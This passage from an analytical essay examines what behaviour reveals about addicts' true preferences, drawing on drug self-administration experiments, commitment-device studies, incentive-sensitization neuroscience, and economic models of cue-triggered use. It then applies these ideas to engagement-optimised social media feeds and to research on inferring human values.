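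In its strongest form, this theory implies that an addict will take the drug whatever the alternative. Carl Hart, a psychologist at Columbia University, has tested this with regular users of cocaine and methamphetamine. In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*, Hart, Haney and colleagues (2000) let people who smoked cocaine choose repeatedly between another dose and $5, in cash or as a voucher for goods. The participants took fewer doses when the alternative was cash than when it was a voucher. In *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans*, Kirkpatrick, Hart and colleagues (2012) found that methamphetamine users chose the drug less often when the alternative was $20 than when it was $5.

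These choices show that users respond to incentives, but not that they would rather abstain. A participant who takes the cash can spend it on cocaine after the experiment, which may be one reason cash worked better than vouchers.

Trials of contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for abstaining, last longer and take place in ordinary life. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, Higgins, Budney and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people the same counselling and also gave half of them vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. In the voucher group, 75% of patients completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% in the other group. The longest continuous abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 weeks without.

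Researchers have found similar effects with opioids. In *Contingency management for treatment of substance use disorders*, Prendergast, Podus and colleagues (2006) combined 47 trials and calculated an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations for opiate use and 0.31 for tobacco. The benefits shrank after treatment ended.

Unlike a price rise, a voucher takes no money from the user, so running out of money cannot explain why people abstain to get one. If a planner always chose the drug when the person could afford it, the person would keep using and lose the vouchers. A weaker theory of compulsion, in which craving overrides what people want only some of the time, could explain both why some patients abstain and why many keep using drugs despite the vouchers.

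A voucher could influence both a rational user like person B in the earlier example and a present-biased user like person A, who gives the future half weight. When they choose, each values using 1 unit more than abstaining, so a voucher worth 1.5 units, received at once, is enough to make either of them abstain that day. The voucher compensates the rational user for giving up something worth having, but the present-biased user would have been 4 units better off abstaining even without it.

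A clinic could try to tell the rational user from the present-biased user by delaying the voucher. The rational user would still abstain for a voucher worth 1.5 units paid next month, while the present-biased user would value it at only 0.75 and use heroin. But a rational user who discounted the future steeply would also reject the delayed voucher, so the clinic could detect impatience but not whether it was a bias.

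Incentives can also work without making people much more patient. Downey and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers paid 61 smokers to abstain and measured how steeply they discounted delayed rewards eight times over four weeks. Their discounting fell only slightly after they stopped smoking. The payments seem to have worked mainly by making abstinence more attractive, and to have done little to change how the smokers made choices.

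### Paying to lose an option

People who expect to abandon a plan can ask for a commitment device, which restricts or penalises their own later choices. A person with consistent preferences gains nothing from one. If they intend to abstain next week, they will abstain anyway, and if their circumstances change, they will want to be free to choose again. Someone who pays to give up an option therefore probably expects that they would otherwise choose it later, against their current wishes.

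Demand for commitment is therefore good evidence of conflict over time. Present bias is one explanation, but a person whose enjoyment of a drug rises at the moment of use, like C in the earlier example, would accept a lock too. People may also sign up to please whoever offers the device.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a commitment device in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, an experiment with 2,000 people. Smokers who accepted deposited their own money in a bank account for six months. They got it back if a urine test then showed that they had not been smoking. Otherwise, the bank gave it to charity.

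Only 11% of the smokers signed up. But the group that received the offer, including those who refused it, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. The difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months, when no money was at stake. If the offer affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 3/0.11 = 27 percentage points.

About two-thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their money. They had expected to be tempted, but many seem to have underestimated how strongly. The contract added a financial loss to the harm of smoking for them, so demand for a commitment device does not show that it will benefit the person who asks for it.

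The refusals, by 89% of smokers, are harder to interpret. Some may have been content to smoke. Naive smokers would have refused because they expected to quit without help. Very sophisticated smokers might have refused because they knew the contract was too weak to stop them from smoking. Others may have needed their savings or distrusted the bank.

Low demand for such contracts is only weak evidence against present bias. Suppose that 20% of present-biased smokers would sign one, compared with 2% of other smokers. If an observer initially gives a smoker a 50% chance of being present-biased, a signature raises that probability to 91%, but a refusal lowers it only to 45%, because most smokers in both groups refuse.

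People are more willing to restrict themselves when doing so is free. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied how about 2,000 Americans used social media, web browsers and YouTube on their phones. They let some participants set daily limits on their future use, and most did. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

They also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their phone use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks afterwards. This suggests that using a phone builds a habit, much as past use does in Becker and Murphy's theory.

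Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model of habit and temptation, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of this phone use. That is almost twice the reduction from the limits. People who don't fully foresee temptation will set limits that are too generous, so some unwanted use remains. But the estimate assumes that what people choose in advance is what they want, and that the extra use is a lapse. That assumption is the researchers' judgment, since the experiment measured only how much the two kinds of choice differ.

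### Patient people who change their minds

Some people may abandon their plans without any present bias. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) describe a driver who cares about the future but cannot see it clearly. The driver sees a pothole far ahead. Steering around it would mean a loss of 2 units and hitting it a loss of 4, but from a distance the driver estimates the loss from hitting it at only 1.3 and drives on.

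Gabaix and Laibson apply this idea to people who give the future full weight but have to imagine how good or bad each outcome will be. The picture they form is right on average, but becomes less reliable for more distant outcomes. A sensible person will therefore rely partly on this picture and partly on what such outcomes are usually like. If the usual value is zero, a person's average estimate of an outcome t days away is its true value multiplied by

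D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the unreliability that each day of delay adds, relative to how much outcomes of this kind vary. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k. Gabaix and Laibson call it as-if discounting.

Suppose that using a drug brings 6 units of enjoyment immediately and 10 units of harm a day later, and that α is 1. At the moment of use, the person sees the enjoyment clearly and on average estimates the harm at 10/2 = 5, so they use the drug. A week earlier, they would on average have estimated the enjoyment at 6/8 = 0.75 and the harm at 10/9 = 1.11, so they would have planned to abstain.

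Even so, this person does not want anyone to lock the drug away. They expect to know more next week, and a lock would force them to act on their present, less reliable estimate. The lock would save them 4 units, but they cannot know this because they do not know the true values.

| Person | Plan for next week | Choice when the time comes | Wants a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, and values the drug | Use | Use | No |
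| Present-biased and sophisticated | Abstain | Use, if there is no lock | Yes |
| Present-biased and naive | Abstain | Use | No |
| Patient, with poor foresight | Abstain | Use | No |

The last two people give the same answers throughout, but they need different help. Better information about the harm would improve the choices of the person with poor foresight. The naive person may already know exactly how bad the harm will be, and may need a restriction that they won't ask for.

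A researcher could try to distinguish impatience from poor foresight by changing how well people can foresee the results of their choices. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will appear more patient when they have more time to think or more experience of the choice, and less patient when they are distracted. They cite experiments in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a similar task that resembled foraging. Tests with delayed sums of money may measure both how well heroin users can picture the later reward and how much they care about it.

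Poor foresight could also explain why Badger and colleagues' participants changed their price, since people who are satisfied have to imagine craving rather than feel it. But it is less convincing as a complete account of heroin use, because Giordano and colleagues' patients discounted heroin more steeply than money despite having been dependent on opioids for an average of 11.9 years. If experience made people foresee the value of heroin more clearly, we might expect the opposite. The patients may, however, have had little experience of living without heroin, and so found it hard to imagine what abstaining would bring.

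### Commitments in both directions

Researchers usually offer devices that help people use less, so they can only detect a wish to use less. Suppose the clinic that sells extra doses for $50 lets patients cancel their orders. A patient who is craving values a dose at $60 and orders one. If they foresee valuing it at only $35 after their next treatment, they have a reason to ask for an order they cannot cancel. A satisfied patient who foresees craving has a reason to ask the clinic to refuse any later order.

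The same person makes both requests for commitment. If the clinic offers only to refuse later orders, it will record demand only from satisfied patients, and might conclude that patients really want to go without the extra dose. If it offers only orders that nobody can cancel, it might conclude by the same reasoning that they really want the dose.

Badger and colleagues' interpretation favours the craving patient, who can better predict what the next craving will be like. Economists who measure self-control problems usually favour the calm patient, who is planning ahead without temptation. Both views are reasonable, since a person can know exactly how strong a craving will be and still judge badly how much to give up for relief. Offering patients more choices between cash and buprenorphine would help measure the $25 gap more precisely, but would not show which price the clinic should use.

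## Evidence other than choice: reports, pleasure and the brain

A clinic may not know whether to use the price a patient names when craving or the one they name when calm, but it could ask the patient. Researchers can also measure how much people enjoy a drug and how their brains respond when they see something that reminds them of it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who has only behaviour. Statements are behaviour too, but pleasure and brain activity are not, so measuring those two might answer questions that choices leave open.

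### What smokers say about stopping

In 2022, 67.7% of the 28.8 million adults who smoked in the US wanted to quit, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. About half (53.3%) tried to, and 8.8% succeeded. The figures were similar in 2015, when 68.0% of smokers wanted to stop and 55.4% had tried in the past year, according to *Quitting Smoking Among Adults* by Babb, Malarcher and colleagues.

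These figures may not apply to heroin. Household surveys are a poor way to reach heroin users, who are more likely than other people to be homeless or in prison. Clinic patients are easier to find, but many came because they wanted to stop or cut down.

Smokers' attempts to quit are better evidence of what they want than their stated wish to quit. Someone who says they want to quit only to please an interviewer has no reason to go through withdrawal, yet about 15 million people said they had made an attempt. But the survey relies on self-reports for the attempts as well. About 9 million smokers did not say that they wanted to quit, so a helper who assumed that all smokers want to stop would often be wrong.

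Becker and Murphy explained failed attempts to quit as a rational search for a method that works. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, point out that people often relapse after the worst of withdrawal is over, sometimes after years of abstinence. A smoker who relapses after a year has already endured most of the discomfort of quitting, so abstaining should look better than it did on the first day. The rational theory can explain the relapse only if something else has changed, such as a new source of stress.

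### Willing and unwilling addicts

"I want to stop" can mean more than one thing. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished some of the meanings in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take heroin. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to act on it. He used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to determine what one does.

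Frankfurt's unwilling addict has one desire to take the drug and another to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. Frankfurt's willing addict has an equally strong craving but is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought that neither could avoid taking the drug. He also described a "wanton" addict, who has conflicting desires and does not care which one he acts on.

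If the craving began to fade, the willing addict would try to restore it, while the unwilling addict would be relieved. A clinic could look for this difference by prescribing a medicine that reduces craving and seeing who keeps taking it. But a patient who stops taking it may be a willing addict who values the craving and wants to keep it, or an unwilling addict whose craving for heroin was stronger than their wish to take the medicine.

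Frankfurt's distinction suggests a rule for preference inference, which is to serve the desire the person wants to win. The unwilling addict's purchases would then count as mistakes. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, which leaves unclear why it should have more authority than a first-order one. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with one of their desires, which settles the question for them.

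However, people can identify with the wrong desire. A gay man brought up to think his desires sinful may sincerely want not to act on them, but few people would now say that a helper should support that wish. Heroin users also live among people who despise what they do, and their wish to be different may come partly from that contempt. An observer who follows Frankfurt's rule has to decide which second-order wishes to trust.

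### When to trust what users say

Bernheim and Rangel give good reasons to take users' statements seriously. Addicts often say that their past use was a mistake, and that they would have been better off at the time, as well as now, if they had acted differently. Some say so while they are using. One man rushed out of his house to find heroin, knowing that it was a disastrous thing to do. This is only one man's story, but he condemned the craving while he felt it, so he had not simply forgotten what craving is like, as a calm patient might.

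Economists usually distrust such statements, because people say what others expect to hear. Bernheim and Rangel mention that pornography accounts for much of what people do on the internet, although few admit in public to enjoying it. The audience therefore affects how much a statement shows. Suppose a listener thinks a heroin user is equally likely to prefer stopping or continuing. A user who prefers to stop says so 95% of the time, whoever asks. A user who prefers to continue claims to want to stop 60% of the time when talking to a doctor, but only 20% of the time when talking to a friend. Hearing "I want to stop" raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 61% for the doctor and to 83% for the friend.

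People's reports of what they want also depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A heroin user who has just listed the harm the drug has done them might be more likely to say they want to stop than one who has just described the relief it brings. People are also partly blind to their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI cannot simply adopt a person's own view of how rational they are, because that view depends on the person's history and on how the issue comes up.

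Withdrawal probably also changes what users say, since Badger and colleagues' patients put a higher price on the same dose when they were craving. An interviewer could ask the same user several times, in different words and conditions, with and without a doctor present. If the answer never changed, it would be hard to dismiss as politeness or a passing mood. But people can hold a mistaken view of themselves for years, so an observer who treats a stable answer as the truth is adding a normative assumption.

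### Wanting and liking in rats

Evidence about pleasure seems to avoid these problems. If heroin users no longer enjoyed heroin, it would be easier to believe that they do not want it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how experiments on rats led them to reject the view, held by most neuroscientists in the 1980s, that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. On that view, a drug that releases a lot of dopamine must be very enjoyable.

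A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. Drugs that block dopamine had no effect on the lip-licking, although researchers had expected them to reduce it. The researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in seeking rewards. The rats never again ate or drank of their own accord, but still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that did not act on dopamine could make them like sweet tastes more. So the rats could still enjoy food but no longer pursued it. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue or eat more food without any sign that they liked it more.

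Robinson and Berridge call this dopamine-driven pull "incentive salience", or "wanting" in quotation marks. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their warning that "wanting" differs from the ordinary sense of the word because it need not involve a conscious goal. In *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson (2016) say that the brain circuits for "wanting" something can be separated from those for liking it.

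Their theory is that repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system more sensitive in vulnerable people. Cues such as a needle or a familiar street then trigger a stronger urge to use than before, and this can last for years after the person stops using. Liking does not increase along with wanting, so a user may pursue a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than at the start.

Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated part of a rat's brain, the amygdala, whenever the rat met a rod that gave mild electric shocks. An ordinary rat avoids such a rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When researchers paired the stimulation with sugar instead, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the opposite.

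An observer who relied on revealed preference would conclude, almost certainly wrongly, that some of these rats like being shocked. Someone could still say that the stimulation gave the rats a new preference for touching the rod, just as the AI in Armstrong's heroin model gave a person a new desire for heroin. The experiment shows that an animal can pursue something without enjoying it. To call the pursuit a mistake, we also have to assume that the animal wants only what it enjoys.

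### The evidence in people

Studies of people mostly fit the distinction. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which reducing people's dopamine lowered how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, yet patients who had become apathetic about rewards gave normal ratings to the taste of milkshakes.

Up to 45% of patients who take Parkinson's medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges. Some begin to gamble or shop compulsively. Others crave a related medicine, L-Dopa, and visit several neurologists to get more of it, although they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do. These patients are especially informative because they started taking a dopamine drug to treat a movement disorder rather than for pleasure. Before treatment, people with Parkinson's disease are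 less likely than others to have such problems.

A ten-year study of drinkers, which is closer to ordinary addiction, found that those who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This supports the claim that wanting can grow without an increase in liking, but contradicts the popular belief that people with addictions no longer enjoy the drug. Robinson and Berridge accept that there is little evidence that liking usually declines, and say that their theory never depended on such a decline.

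The study also shows how hard it is to infer a preference from wanting and liking. Suppose a drinker's rating of how much they like alcohol stays at 7 out of 10, while their rating of how much they want it rises from 5 to 9. The ratings do not show how much wanting a liking of 7 would justify, so they do not establish that 9 is too much. Perhaps the drinker wanted alcohol too little at first. Even if the later wanting is excessive, someone who rates their liking at 7 may have good reason to drink some alcohol.

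### Morphine that felt like a placebo

The case against trusting choices would be stronger if people worked for a drug that they did not enjoy at all. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, tested this with five volunteers who had a history of injecting heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. Each dose was available for a week, and the volunteers rated how much they liked it and said what they thought it was.

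| Dose | Volunteers who kept working for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | None | The baseline for comparison |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | 4 of 5 | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 and 15 mg | 5 of 5 | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | 5 of 5 | Liked it and identified it as "dope" |

Surprisingly, four volunteers kept pressing the lever for the lowest dose, 3.75 mg of morphine, although their ratings did not show that they had felt anything. Boredom does not explain this, because the volunteers did not keep pressing for a placebo. Lamb and colleagues concluded that a drug's power to keep people taking it does not always depend on its pleasant effects.

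With only five volunteers, however, the ratings could have missed a small effect. Someone with little else to do might press 3,000 times for a slight easing of discomfort without describing that as liking a drug. The result also applies to only one of the four doses, and the volunteers liked the highest one. People who buy heroin on the street usually want a dose they can feel, so this experiment does not show that they get no pleasure from heroin.

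A later experiment suggests that the motivation to take low doses is weak. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let people work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the payment to $2 for each completed set of responses, people worked less for the lowest dose that had previously kept them working, but no less for the highest. If a few dollars can weaken the motivation to take a barely noticeable dose, that motivation is a poor model of a habit that someone continues even when it makes them lose their job and family.

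In a similar experiment described by Robinson and Berridge, Marian Fischman let cocaine users press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons delivered nothing and often insisted that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their mistake about what they had just done is a reason for caution about their other statements. But it concerned a dose too small to notice, so it is little reason to doubt someone who says, after ten years of heroin use, that they wish they had never started.

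### Rival accounts of the pull

Neuroscientists disagree about what drives addiction, and their accounts differ on what a heroin user wants. On the older view, which George Koob and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, people become addicted when they start taking a drug to escape withdrawal and other distress. A user who takes heroin for this reason may be choosing competently, because each dose brings relief worth having, though they may still wish they had never needed it.

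Robinson and Berridge object that many people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal is fairly mild. This is a good objection to the view that distress fully explains addiction, but it is weaker for a person who uses heroin every day, because opioid withdrawal is severe and begins within hours of the last dose.

Other researchers explain addiction as habit. In one example, a smoker was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. A cigarette that someone lights without noticing reveals almost nothing about what he wants. But heroin users often have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase, and the problems change from day to day. Robinson and Berridge argue that nobody can do all this out of habit. This seems right, and it means that most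 of a heroin user's planning works well. If there is a fault in the planning, it is in how the goal is selected.

Critics have also questioned the role of dopamine. Some think that addicts have too little dopamine activity, not too much, because brain scans often find fewer dopamine receptors of one type. Robinson and Berridge reply that the loss may result from heavy drug use, and that scans find a strong response to drug cues in the same people. Other critics claim that heroin does not raise dopamine, or that animals will take opioids without dopamine. Robinson and Berridge answer that opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by suppressing the cells that normally restrain it, but they accept that some opioids may raise it more than others. They are defending their own theory, and these disputes continue.

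Some critics deny that drug use is ever compulsive, because addicts respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge agree that people are not passively moved by cravings, but propose that an urge can be resistible on each occasion and still win eventually. If someone faces one temptation a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one, their chance of getting through a year without a lapse is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3%. A single relapse is therefore very weak evidence that a person prefers to use. But a 99% chance of resisting would not explain why someone gives in on nine days out of ten, which would require a far stronger urge.

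### Cues that trigger use

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel used this brain research to build a formal model of addiction. They start from three premises: addicts' use is often a mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger more mistakes, and they understand this about themselves and try to manage it.

In the model, a person is either in a cold mode, where they choose what they prefer, or in a hot mode, where they take the drug regardless of what they prefer. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on how much they have used before, which cues they happen to encounter, and how they live. For example, going to a party is more enjoyable than staying at home but more likely to trigger use. Rehabilitation is unpleasant and expensive but guarantees abstinence while it lasts.

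In their 2005 paper, Bernheim and Rangel simulated a drug like heroin, with 51 levels of addiction from 0 to 50. At the highest levels, cues trigger unwanted use in up to 80% of weeks, or up to 40% if the person stays at home. People at the lowest levels go out. People begin to stay at home between levels 5 and 10, and are very likely to enter rehabilitation between levels 15 and 30. Above level 35, most give up trying to abstain and use the drug nearly all the time.

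Someone who tries to abstain but still goes out could therefore use the drug in eight weeks out of ten without ever choosing to. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the person clearly prefers the drug. The observer would learn more from whether the person gives up parties or pays for rehabilitation, since people make those choices in the cold mode.

Cold choices can also mislead an observer. A person above level 35 often chooses the drug calmly and deliberately, partly because an attempt to abstain would probably fail, but may still prefer a life without it. Overall use in the simulation also responds strongly to price, falling by 0.97% when the price rises by 1%, so a market in which many users act by mistake can look like one in which everyone weighs the costs. Bernheim and Rangel chose the numbers to resemble heroin rather than estimating them from data on users,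 so the simulation shows only that such a market is possible.

### Why they call the hot mode a mistake

Although a modeler can label any choice a mistake, Bernheim and Rangel say that brain research justifies the label in the case of addiction. They rely on experiments in which monkeys saw a signal a few seconds before receiving a reward. At first, the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the reward arrived. After training, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and fired more for larger rewards. Bernheim and Rangel interpret this as a system that learns to forecast pleasure, which they call the hedonic forecasting mechanism.

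For ordinary goods, the forecasting mechanism learns from the pleasure that follows. Addictive drugs also act on it directly, so it comes to predict more pleasure than the drug delivers. Suppose a meal and a dose of heroin each bring 4 units of pleasure. The forecast for the meal settles at 4, but the drug's direct effect raises the forecast for heroin to 9. If the dose also takes away 6 units through lost money and worse health, a person who follows the forecast expects to gain 3 but loses 2. They can try to override the impulse by thinking about the consequences, but they cannot correct the forecast.

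On this argument, an observer should discount choices that follow a cue and respect those that do not, including choices to use drugs. This rule is more disciplined than discounting any choice the observer dislikes. The argument also fits other behaviour that Bernheim and Rangel describe. Some addicts enter locked clinics because they expect to crave the drug and want to be unable to act on the craving. Some therapies help people abstain by teaching them to avoid cues or direct their attention elsewhere, without giving them new information about the drug.

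### Whether "malfunction" assumes the answer

A thermometer that reads 9 degrees when the temperature is 4 is faulty because its purpose is to measure temperature. The dopamine system is faulty in the same way only if its purpose is to forecast pleasure. Much of Bernheim and Rangel's argument depends on their description of the system as a "hedonic forecasting mechanism". They acknowledge in a footnote that neuroscientists do not use this term, and that they coined it to describe the system's role in economic terms.

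Robinson and Berridge, whose work they draw on, say the same system produces a pull towards rewards. A pull of 9 can't be wrong in the way that a forecast of 9 is wrong if the pleasure turns out to be 4, because a pull is not a prediction. If the 9 measures how much the person wants heroin, then accepting a loss of 6 to get it is a good decision. An observer can call the pull excessive only after deciding that the person wants pleasure, health or something else that heroin does not provide.

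Another economist, George Loewenstein, interpreted the hot mode differently. Bernheim and Rangel note that in his models, a person in the hot mode applies a "false" utility function. In theirs, the person has one set of preferences, and the process for acting on them breaks down. The problem is in the reward function in Loewenstein's version and in the planner in Bernheim and Rangel's, but both can describe the same purchases and brain activity. Without the word "false", Loewenstein's version describes a person who really does want heroin after seeing a needle.

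Bernheim and Rangel could reply that experienced pleasure is a reasonable standard, since people generally want their lives to go well and to feel good. Many heroin users would accept that standard for their heroin use. But it also counts as mistakes some choices that few people would consider mistakes. Someone may train for a marathon, or nurse a dying parent, knowing that it will bring little pleasure. Many people also expect more pleasure from a new car than they get. Bernheim and Rangel need a reason to treat heroin differently, and could point out that drugs distort the forecast chemically. That distinguishes heroin from cars, but only for someone who already accepts that the system's function is to forecast pleasure.

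### Alice's two algorithms

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show both how much an observer could learn by looking inside a person's head and why the observer would still need to interpret what they saw. Alice is playing against Bob and has a full house of three kings and two tens. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare hands.

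Alice may want to win money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this situation, the two aims are exact opposites, and her call fits both. An observer who could read the algorithm in her head might find either of these:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How it estimates her chance of winning | From the cards | From Bob's behaviour |
| Rule | Call if the chance is above 50% | Call if the chance is below 50% |
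| Apparent aim | Win money | Let Bob win |

If we ignore Bob's behaviour, he could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one of them beats Alice. The first algorithm therefore gives her a 99.9% chance of winning, and she calls because she expects to win. The second might give her only a 20% chance because Bob seems confident, and she calls because she expects to lose. She calls in both cases, but the internal process shows whether she is trying to win or lose.

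This works only if the observer knows what each part of the algorithm represents. In the example, the variable "P_win" seems to mean the probability that Alice wins. Suppose the number in the second algorithm is really the probability that Bob wins. A value of 20% then means that Alice thinks he is bluffing, and under the rule she calls when he will probably lose. The steps and numbers are the same, but now she is trying to win his money. Computer scientists call the task of connecting a symbol to what it stands for "symbol grounding".

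Neuroscientists have to infer what a brain signal represents from its causes and effects. The monkeys' dopamine neurons fired more when a larger reward was coming. This fits a forecast of pleasure and a pull towards the reward equally well, because animals usually enjoy the rewards they seek. The experiments on rats separated the two by using facial expressions as an independent sign of pleasure. This was an advance, but it depends on the assumption that a rat licking its lips is enjoying itself.

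Armstrong and Mindermann add that people would normally discover what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. If she called only when she was sure to win, most people would conclude that she wanted money. But they would be assuming that she acts on her aims when she has all the facts. Similarly, an observer might watch a heroin user on a calm day, far from any dealer, and conclude that the user really wants to abstain. The observer would be assuming that people act on their aims when they are calm.

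## Records from deployed systems that learn from use

Social media companies infer the preferences of hundreds of millions of people from their behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would reply to it, retweet it or spend at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes such algorithms as optimising for revealed preferences, because they treat engagement with an item as a sign that the user wants to see it. Some chatbot companies treat a thumbs-up similarly.

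These companies have far more data than any experimenter who studies heroin users, but nearly all of it is about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies to a perfect record of someone's scrolling just as it does to a perfect record of heroin purchases.

### When a longer visit is a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a feed can fail its users even when the company puts their happiness ahead of advertising revenue, if it measures only engagement. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

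In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at one item after another. An impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2 share control, as in Peysakhovich's model. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

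System 2 enjoys the feed for a while and then has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Until it has had enough, an item is worth v to it on average, and afterwards an item is worth nothing. Every item also takes up time that the user could have spent on something else, which is worth W. The average length of a visit, T, and its average net benefit to system 2, S, are then

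T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items system 2 wanted, and the second covers the items the user sees only because system 1 keeps going. System 2 can foresee this, so the user stays away if S would be negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so system 2 wants five items on average. The first five rows of the table vary only in moreishness. In the last row, the content has no moreishness but holds system 2's interest for longer.

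| Feed | Average visit (items) | Net benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 5 | 10 |
| p = 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| p = 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| p = 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| p = 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| p = 0, and system 2 wants nine items | 9 | 18 |

As moreishness rises to 0.9, visits become nearly three times as long and lose nine-tenths of their benefit. At just over 0.9, the user abruptly quits. A company that adjusted moreishness to maximise visit length would settle just below the level at which the user quits, where the user gains almost nothing. Two of the feeds have an average visit of nine items, but one is worth three times as much to the user. The company cannot tell from visit length alone which of the two it is running.

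Moreish content can be good for people. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised an item's value from 3 to 3.4, because gripping videos are often better videos, the net benefit would rise from 10 to 11. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, there are only two possible reasons. The most engaging feed may be more moreish than the best one, or it may hold system 2's interest for longer with less valuable items, as when someone who wants to fix a tap has to watch ten short videos instead of one good one. The second problem can affect even a person with no impulsive system. If nothing in the feed is very moreish and all the items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best thing a company can do for its users.

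Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to tell which situation it is in. It could ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. In the feed with p at 0.9, average satisfaction would peak at about 3.7 for visits of nine items and fall to about 0.7 for visits of 20. The company could also check whether longer visits come with fewer visitors, or insert a reminder to take a break and see how many people leave at once. Users still enjoying the feed would ignore the reminder, but it would give those who were merely hooked a chance to leave.

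Each of these checks requires the company to assume something about the user beforehand, for example that a reminder activates system 2 and does not simply annoy people. Kleinberg and colleagues, like Peysakhovich, assume that system 2's preferences are the person's own. Someone who thinks system 1 is the better judge of a good evening could accept every number in the table except those in the last column. Sudden quitting does not settle which system's preferences are the person's own either, since Becker and Murphy explained it without any inner conflict.

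### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm had inferred people wanted with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension kept the algorithm's choices hidden while collecting them. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

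People choose whom to follow, so the chronological feed already reflects some of their deliberate choices. The comparison isolates what the algorithm adds, and the table gives this difference in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
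| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed. By that measure, users clearly prefer it. When asked, they say they prefer it only slightly, and they like its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The disagreement is small, and for tweets in general both measures show a preference for the algorithm's feed.

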